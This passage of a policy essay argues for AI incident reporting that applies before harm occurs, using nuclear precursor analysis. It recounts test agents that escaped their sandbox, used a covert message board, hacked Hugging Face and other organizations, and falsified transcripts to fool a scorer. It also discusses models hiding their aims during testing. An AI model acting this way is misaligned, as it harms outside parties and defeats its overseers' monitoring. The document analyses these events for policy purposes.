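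Several people had seen the danger in time. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had investigated Davis-Besse. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent an analysis of the misleading water level to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. Yet the utilities running similar reactors never received instructions for their operators.

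A reporting trigger based on harm would have missed Davis-Besse, because nobody was hurt and the reactor survived. The regulator learned of this precursor anyway, but the people who understood the warning did not get it to the control room operators who needed it. An earlier trigger for AI incidents could fail in the same way if the agency that received the reports did not pass on what it learned.

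The case also shows the limits of Perrow's theory, which he applied to transcripts from Three Mile Island. The combination of failures baffled the operators, but engineers outside the control room had already worked it out. However, few precursors resemble the later accident as closely as Davis-Besse did, and Davis-Besse is famous because an accident followed. To judge how much an ordinary precursor matters, an analyst has to estimate how likely it was to become an accident.

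### How precursor analysis works

The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor Program in summer 1979 to make such estimates. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the agency analyze precursors as they occurred, and the Three Mile Island accident made the work more urgent. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how the program developed. The method has four steps.

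1. **Record events.** Federal rules require plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from the conditions of their license, whether or not any harm results. For the years 1969 to 1979, analysts had about 19,400 of these reports.
2. **Screen them.** Reviewers looked for events that could form part of a path to severe damage to a reactor core. They kept, for example, any event with two or more failures and any complete loss of power from outside the plant. They ended up with 169 precursors.
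3. **Estimate the chance of escalation.** Analysts use an event tree, a diagram that starts from what happened and branches at every later point where a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. They estimate the probability of each branch, multiply along every path that ends in core damage, and add up the results.
4. **Combine the precursors.** To estimate how often the severe accident will happen, analysts add up the escalation probabilities and divide by the period of observation.

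As a made-up example of the third step, suppose a relief valve has stuck open, so the analyst treats that failure as certain. Suppose also that operators wrongly cut back the emergency pumps one time in 10, and that they fail to correct 1 in 20 of those mistakes in time. The chance of core damage by this path is 1/10 × 1/20, or 1 in 200.

For the fourth step, if *n* precursors occur in *T* years and have escalation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the estimated rate of severe accidents is

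(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*

If an industry records 40 precursors in 10 years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is 0.04. That is 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years on average.

An industry that counts only catastrophes learns much less about its risk than one that also counts the events that precede them. Suppose a company performs a risky operation 100 times without a catastrophe. If each trial is independent and has a probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of 100 safe trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, which is therefore the upper bound on the risk per trial at 95% confidence. The company's record is consistent with no risk at all or with an average of one catastrophe every 40 trials.

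The same calculation applied to time gives an upper bound of about 0.3 catastrophes a year after ten years without one, which is 75 times the estimate from precursors. An industry that relied only on years without a catastrophe would need about 750 of them to lower the bound to 0.004 a year. It would be unlikely to get them, since at that rate it should expect three catastrophes in 750 years.

In the NRC's first results for real reactors, the 169 precursors implied 2.3 episodes of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). American plants had accumulated a little over 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, so this rate implies about one such accident, which matches what happened. However, a single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates. For 1980 and 1981, analysts found about as many precursors per year, but the estimated rate of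 severe core damage fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, extra protective features and precursors in which failures were less closely linked.

The program now sorts events by their probability of leading to core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, that probability is generally at least 1 in a million for a precursor, 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor, and 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" one. Some events qualify even though nothing dramatic has happened. If a pump breaks, for example, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was out of service. Davis-Besse appeared on the list again in 2002, when inspectors found cracked nozzles, damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, and other faults. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*,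 put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

### How far to trust the estimates

The count of 40 precursors in the example is fairly reliable. By chance it might have been 30 or 50, which would change the estimate by a quarter, but an error in the escalation probability matters far more.

| Chance that each precursor escalates | Catastrophes per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
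| 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |

*Estimated rate from 40 precursors in 10 years*

Ten years without a catastrophe would be good evidence against the last row, since 0.4 is above the upper bound of 0.3. That record would hardly help distinguish the other three rows.

Event trees can also omit paths to an accident. Reyes reported that about 26% of the precursors found between 1993 and 2004 involved a starting event or a type of failure that the plant's own risk model did not explicitly include. Reyes did not conclude that every missing item needed to be added, but the models had these omissions despite the industry's decades of operating experience. Even if analysts get every escalation probability right, the sum leaves out the risk of accidents that pass through no recorded precursor.

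In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they found analysis impractical or lacked information. Work on the events of 1982 and 1983 did not begin until 1994. Sattison also warns against using the program's reports to infer overall trends in risk, because the selection criteria and the models changed so often.

Some precursors also deserve more attention than others. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors in the decade to 2024. Two of them, both starting with a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have given those two events less than 3% of the weight.

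This is also the main problem with fixed ratios between small accidents and large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed the best-known ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), with 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 no-injury accidents for every accident with a major injury. Safety managers often took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones proportionately. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed that inference in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) and noted that nobody could check the original data.

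Small and large accidents often have different causes. A drop in the number of people slipping on a refinery's stairs is weak evidence that the refinery is less likely to explode. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

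The nuclear figures support the same conclusion. Reyes found that between 1993 and 2004, precursors with escalation probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 became less common, while those between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 became more common. Part of the increase came from broader analysis and the Northeast blackout of 2003, so plants had not necessarily become worse at avoiding minor problems. Someone who assumed a fixed ratio of minor to serious precursors would have wrongly inferred from the increase that serious ones were rising too.

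Precursor analysis avoids this mistake by tracing how a particular event could have led to a particular accident. It therefore supports earlier reporting better than any ratio does, but it is also more demanding, because someone has to know the path from the event to the accident.

### What carries over to AI

An AI agency could copy the first step, recording events, but from a much weaker position than the NRC's. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison describes compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute." Even so, one of the ten precursors Hunter lists for 2024, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, came from an inspection finding rather than an operator report. AI developers have no resident inspectors. Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, notes that catalogs of AI incidents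 rely on media reports, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a near miss that stays inside a company.

The third step is the hardest to copy for AI. Analysts can use years of valve reports to estimate how often a valve sticks. Nobody has a reliable list of the ways an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment could cause a catastrophe, or any record of how often each next step occurs. If developers reported 40 agent breakouts over a decade, any row of the table might apply, or the rate might be far below the one in the first row. Sattison writes that a precursor program needs risk assessment mature enough for people to trust that it has identified the likely accident sequences, and AI risk assessment is not yet that mature.

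The agency could still screen reports without numbers. For events before 1987, the NRC's program selected precursors using written criteria and reviewers' judgment, with no numerical cutoff. An AI agency could likewise look for events where two safeguards failed together, or where a system did something its developer had believed impossible. It could tell other developers about the fault without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe had been 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The engineers who understood Davis-Besse did not need an exact probability to see what operators should do.

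AI systems also change faster than reactors. The NRC's estimated rate fell by a factor of about 14 after Three Mile Island, partly because plants changed, so the old escalation probabilities no longer described the new plants. A new AI model may be better at finding a flaw that its predecessor missed, and the old record could then make the flaw look safer than it has become. Lessons about the test environment and monitoring should last longer, because a company may keep both while replacing its model several times. Similarly, operators at different plants shared the mistaken instinct about water levels.

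In some respects, precursors should be easier to see in AI than in other industries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of criteria for escalating reports to ten AI incidents and identified cases in which a developer can observe the dangerous event but not the harm. A company may detect that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied the model's weights. Any injury then happens outside the company's systems, perhaps months later and in another country, so the precursor may be the only part the developer ever sees.

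People can see an event without treating it as a warning. Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for identifying incidents that call for international coordination or an alert. The criteria identified a near miss in which a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed, but they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves describe as a near miss. The researchers also found that judging incidents one at a time hides patterns, and they recommend assessing minor incidents together when these share a root cause. The same problem arises in Turner's incubation periods, which consist of events that look minor on their own.

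### A model that conceals its aims

The systems discussed so far don't try to hide their faults. A relief valve works the same way whether or not inspectors are present. An AI model might hide its faults while it is being tested, in which case a catastrophe could come without a visible precursor.

Suppose training produces a capable model with aims that its developer would reject. If the model can work out that the developer would retrain it or shut it down on discovering those aims, it has a reason to behave well for as long as the developer can still intervene. It would then pass its tests and do useful work, and would first visibly misbehave when it expected to succeed. Unlike in Perrow's accidents, the surprise would be deliberate. Bostrom later called this a "treacherous turn."

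If such a model existed, a clean record would be poor evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model conceals dangerous aims. If the model would get through the year without an incident whether or not it had such aims, a clean year should leave the regulator's estimate at 10%. If a concealing model had a 50% chance of revealing itself during the year, a clean year should lower the estimate to about 5%. The value of the record depends on how often concealment fails and whether anyone would notice.

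One reply is that models will be bad at concealment before they are good at it, as Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis implies. Companies also run many copies of a model, which gives them more chances to notice a slip. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a noticeable slip, at least one would be almost certain in 10,000 runs. But that calculation assumes the runs are independent, and copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. If a model misbehaves only in circumstances that no test reproduces, 10,000 clean tests may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

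The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found misbehavior easily in tests it disclosed in August 2026. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a real person into running malicious code. No harm resulted from the tests. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, unlike the agent in the Hugging Face breach that July.

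These agents produced many visible precursors, which is evidence that today's models give some warning. But testers can count only the misbehavior they detect, so the result cannot show how much a more careful model would hide. The testers also watched the agents closely in a controlled test, and companies may not watch ordinary use as closely.

Even if models are bad at concealment at first, this gives useful warning only if they stay bad at it long enough for people to find and fix the problem. A law that requires developers to report what they detect also can't give more warning than their monitoring provides.

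The possibility of concealment is therefore a serious objection to treating an absence of reports as proof of safety, but a weaker objection to early reporting itself. If a model gives no sign before it acts, a harm-based trigger provides no warning either. A pre-harm trigger can still catch thefts, accidents and models that are bad at concealment.

A pre-harm trigger can also cover hazards that don't depend on the model's behavior. In the nuclear program, faults that analysts found before anything set off an accident outnumbered events such as power losses by about two to one between 1993 and 2004. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed for decades. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, an earthquake might have broken a pipe and flooded important safety pumps. This hazard had existed for more than 28 years when it was recorded in 2001. An AI developer can similarly discover that its monitoring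 has stopped recording, or that a test environment has an open connection to the internet. The developer can find these faults without knowing the model's intentions, which the model may be able to hide.

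## What the 2026 agent breakouts showed about harm-based triggers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but state officials decided that the law did not require a report of the breach. Anthropic and Google soon disclosed similar cases, and more came to light at OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these cases, so it is the best test of what a harm-based trigger misses and what an earlier trigger might have caught.

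### Two months of early signs

According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in an internal service that agents used to install software. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, but others found the note, added their own, and began using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed this access and some of the messages.

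On the same day, agents doing unrelated research work found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but it was a smaller case of the same behavior against the same company more than six weeks earlier.

OpenAI had two more chances to see what was happening. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By July 4, the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed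 its hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Other employees had seen the board in May and again in June. The relevant facts were scattered among employees, as in Turner's incubation periods.

By July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the board. Many were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym, which included some impossible tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold something useful. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of its production systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. No human had told them to do any of this.

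### How the breach became public

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets. By then it had closed the security holes and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

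OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI began its investigation on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, when an alert flagged strange activity on its systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The two companies then realized they were probably investigating the same event.

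Hugging Face knew about the damage but did not know what had caused it. OpenAI had logs that showed the cause, but it had not noticed the damage, so even a very low harm threshold would not have led it to report before July 20.

When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, it described the escape and the attack but not the warning signs in May and June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI employees revealed the May activity later, at the Black Hat security conference. In the technical report, published on August 26, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

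Outside researchers published findings on the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

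The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task honestly, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, restricting it to June 26 through July 13, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. They did not examine the events in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR reports that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to the conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that they made some judgment calls with the aim of keeping companies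 willing to invite outsiders in. There was also so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which matters more for choosing a reporting trigger. The public has only OpenAI's own account of that. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

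### Applying California's four categories

On the natural reading, the breakouts did not meet three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident, because nobody died or was injured and the losses were far from catastrophic. The result is strangest for loss of control. Hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company, and on July 19 agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. These agents were clearly outside their developer's control, but California would have required a report under this category only if somebody had been hurt.

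The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the breach might meet some of its conditions but doubted it met all of them. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But they may have simply used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company.

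METR later settled part of this question by finding that the agents had falsified their own transcripts, which shows they were trying to hide something. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than subvert the company's controls or monitoring. That reply is not very convincing, because people at OpenAI would also rely on those transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

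The condition that the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the breach caused limited financial loss and came nowhere near causing mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk to some extent. OpenAI, however, called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The breach may also have revealed an existing risk without increasing it, and SB 53 does not specify whether that meets the condition.

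California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the office, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

California's officials announced their reading at the hearing 16 days before METR published its evidence about the transcripts, so the public had not yet seen the facts most relevant to the only category that could apply. An official's testimony is not a court ruling, and the state's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the breach. But a developer deciding whether to report a similar event would reasonably take Snow's answer as guidance.

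The legislature should have expected this result. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, called it "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had reached its thresholds. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the breach. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

### Whether OpenAI owed Europe a report

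On July 31, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20 and went public on July 21, so the Commission probably learned of the link within about a day.

It is less clear that OpenAI had to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, say that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but they doubt that the AI Act required it. The breach killed or injured no one, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and, arguably, did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are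 not binding. Herbosch (2026), however, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

The Act's wording is vague enough to support both positions. DLA Piper (2025) had already observed that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or unclear. The strongest argument for including the breach is probably that it caused "serious harm to property," but lawyers could dispute whether copied code and stolen credentials count as harm to property and whether the harm was serious.

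A separate dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' incidents happened during internal testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act exempts such testing. This argument is stronger for the model that drove most of the attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI was already selling a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards.

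The AI Office followed up anyway. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models escaping control.

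The Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would give the Commission a case even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

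Europe's reporting trigger may be no better suited to this kind of event than California's, but the weakness mattered less in Europe. Once the AI Office knew about the breach, it could demand more information, regardless of who had told it or whether the company had been required to report. That power is much less useful when nobody tells the office about an incident.

### The other breakouts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own past tests. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into a real organization. None of the three organizations had noticed. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the tests, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic left the internet accessible. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no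 internet access, so it treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The older models continued after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google announced on September 18 that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as permitted by the test. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

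SB 53's deception category would be even harder to apply to these cases than to the Hugging Face breach. According to the companies, the models were mistaken about where they were or what they could do, and did not trick their developers.

The slowest notice to a government came from OpenAI, after one of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

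| Case | When the developer discovered it | Whom it told, and when | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20; the European Commission before the public; the public on July 21 | None in California, according to the state; disputed in the EU |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Between July 21 and July 30 | The European Commission before the public; the public on July 30 | None clear in the US; disputed in the EU |
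| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About a month before it told Australia | The Australian government, through a public inbox | None clear in the US |
| Three companies (Google) | Probably by late July | The public on September 18, after a newspaper's inquiry | None clear in the US; the EU definition raises the same doubts |

*Discovery and disclosure of four agent breakouts in 2026. Google's discovery date is an inference from the reported delay.*

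OpenAI made its public statement about Hugging Face well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a reportable incident. Its notice to Australia took about twice that long, and Google's disclosure took about four times that long. Voluntary disclosure therefore did not consistently meet the deadline the law would have set, even within one company.

The Hugging Face case may also make voluntary disclosure look more dependable than it is. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had announced the attack, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers in their evidence. OpenAI might well have disclosed the breach without this pressure, but it would have been hard to keep secret. The Medicare and Gemini cases are better evidence of what companies do under less pressure.

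Other episodes took longer to become public. Mission Local notes that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model meant to practice filling out a US government form had found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The episode caused no evident harm, so no harm-based trigger would cover it, however low the threshold.

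The White House's AI task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

### What an earlier trigger might have caught

On three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed signs that agents had reached the internet without permission or interfered with the company's internal systems. If California had required developers to report such incidents, the reports would have been due by the dates in the table, which count New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline from the day staff noticed the signs.

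| What staff noticed | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and forbidden internet access | About May 26 | About May 29 | About June 10 |
| Agents scanning the internal network | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Administrator-level control of an internal service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |

*Hypothetical deadlines for reports on the early signs at OpenAI*

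The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. All three reports would have been due before then under the 72-hour deadline, but only the first would have been under the 15-day deadline. An earlier trigger would have needed a short deadline as well, because the last two signs came within two weeks of the attack.

A report might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's responders had more information than any short report would contain, and they let the June test continue. An agency that received a few sentences about agents leaving each other notes might reasonably have taken no action. The best argument for a report in this case is that somebody at OpenAI would have had to gather the facts from the different teams, and the leaders who didn't know about the message board in July might have learned about it that way. That is plausible, but the evidence from 2026 can't confirm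 it.

There is better evidence that information about one company's accident helps others find theirs. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and it found three, about one in every 47,000 runs it reviewed. If OpenAI had published what it knew in June, Anthropic might have started looking a month sooner. But OpenAI's announcement was public, and a confidential report to a state agency would have had the same effect only if the agency had passed on the warning.

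The cases also show that the public can learn a lot about incidents without a legal duty to report them. OpenAI's technical report contains far more than the date and short description that SB 53 requires, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public heard of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers, and takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws. We can't tell from the known cases how large those gaps are, because they exclude any breakout that the developer kept quiet and the victim failed to notice. For example, the three organizations that Claude entered would still be unaware of it if Anthropic had not reviewed its records and disclosed what it found.

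None of these events was a catastrophe, and nobody knows how close any came to one. But they show that precursors are common enough to report. The earlier model assumed that companies would report one precursor a year, while in 2026 there were at least five cases of agents acting on outside systems without permission. These cases don't show how often such an event would lead to mass casualties. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own when it detected that it had reached the real internet.

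Lowering California's harm threshold would not have required a report in time to warn Hugging Face, although a skeptic of earlier triggers could argue that this change is enough because the company suffered real harm. If the law had counted any intrusion into an outside company's production systems as harm, OpenAI would have had to report the breach once it made the connection on July 20. OpenAI could have reported the message board in May, the network scan in June or the takeover of the internal service on July 5 while there was still time to warn Hugging Face, but the law would not have covered those events.

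## How triggers that precede harm are written, and whether they are speculative

A law that covered the early signs at OpenAI would have to describe them in words that a company could apply within a few days. Officials in California, New York and Brussels have drafted triggers that companies could meet before anyone came to harm, and lawmakers have since removed or narrowed most of them. Some drafts required a company only to notice that something had happened, while others required it to judge whether a catastrophe had become more likely. That judgment is much harder to make, and it is the main reason critics call early triggers speculative.

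### Triggers that lawmakers wrote and then dropped

California's first attempt was Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any "artificial intelligence safety incident." An event counted if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through at least one of four routes:

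- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a crime that a model committed with limited human oversight. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. A developer had to report if it concluded that one of these harms had become more likely, even if none had happened.

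Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical." He vetoed it in September 2024, and his stated reasons were mostly about which models it covered. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, and that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

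New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a list of events very similar to SB 1047's. A listed event counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, whereas SB 1047 required the event itself to increase the risk. An agent breakout that exposes a months-old weakness would arguably meet New York's test but not SB 1047's. New York dropped this wording when its 2026 amendments aligned the act with SB 53.

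SB 53 once had broader triggers than it has now. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, sets out four categories of critical safety incident, two of which required no harm. The committee then added a fifth, which would have required a developer to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold set in the developer's own safety protocol. Companies already used such thresholds. The committee cited Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

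By September the bill looked quite different.

| Event | July 2025, with the committee's changes | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without any harm | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
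| First crossing of the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable without any harm | Dropped |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Reportable | Reportable |

*How SB 53's reporting triggers changed during 2025*

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists changes made to "address opposition concerns," including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats that item and describes a system for reporting incidents "that have materialized." Neither analysis attributes the change to a particular opponent.

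Opponents had raised several complaints in July. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that the definition of catastrophic risk included "hypothetical scenarios." A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. It also pointed out that a developer cannot report what happens to a model that someone else has modified and now runs. That last point is fair, and SB 1047 had already addressed it by covering modified versions only if the developer controlled them.

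The September amendments narrowed the law but did little to reduce its vagueness, and they made it harder to apply. Whether a thief has copied a file of weights is among the most definite questions in this subject, yet the amended law covers such a theft only if somebody is hurt. The deception category now includes the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk," which is vaguer than anything in the July version.

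The amendments also made the committee's explanation inconsistent with the bill. Both analyses use the same example of an incident that a developer must report to law enforcement immediately: the developer discovers that its model helped develop a bioweapon. It was already doubtful that the July text covered this discovery, because helping with a weapon was not itself a listed incident, though it might have counted as a first crossing of the developer's own threshold. Under the September text, the discovery is not a critical safety incident until the weapon hurts someone.

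The EU similarly narrowed its definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. "Might have led" describes a near miss, and "might lead" covers events whose consequences are still to come. The final Act has only "leads to." Even the original wording would not have covered most of the events discussed here, because the proposal applied it to high-risk systems and had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

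### The objection that companies cannot report a forecast

SB 1047 would have required a company to decide within three days whether an event had raised the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened. To decide that, the company would have needed a theory of how such a disaster would come about. Experts have several such theories, and they can disagree about whether a given event raised the risk and by how much.

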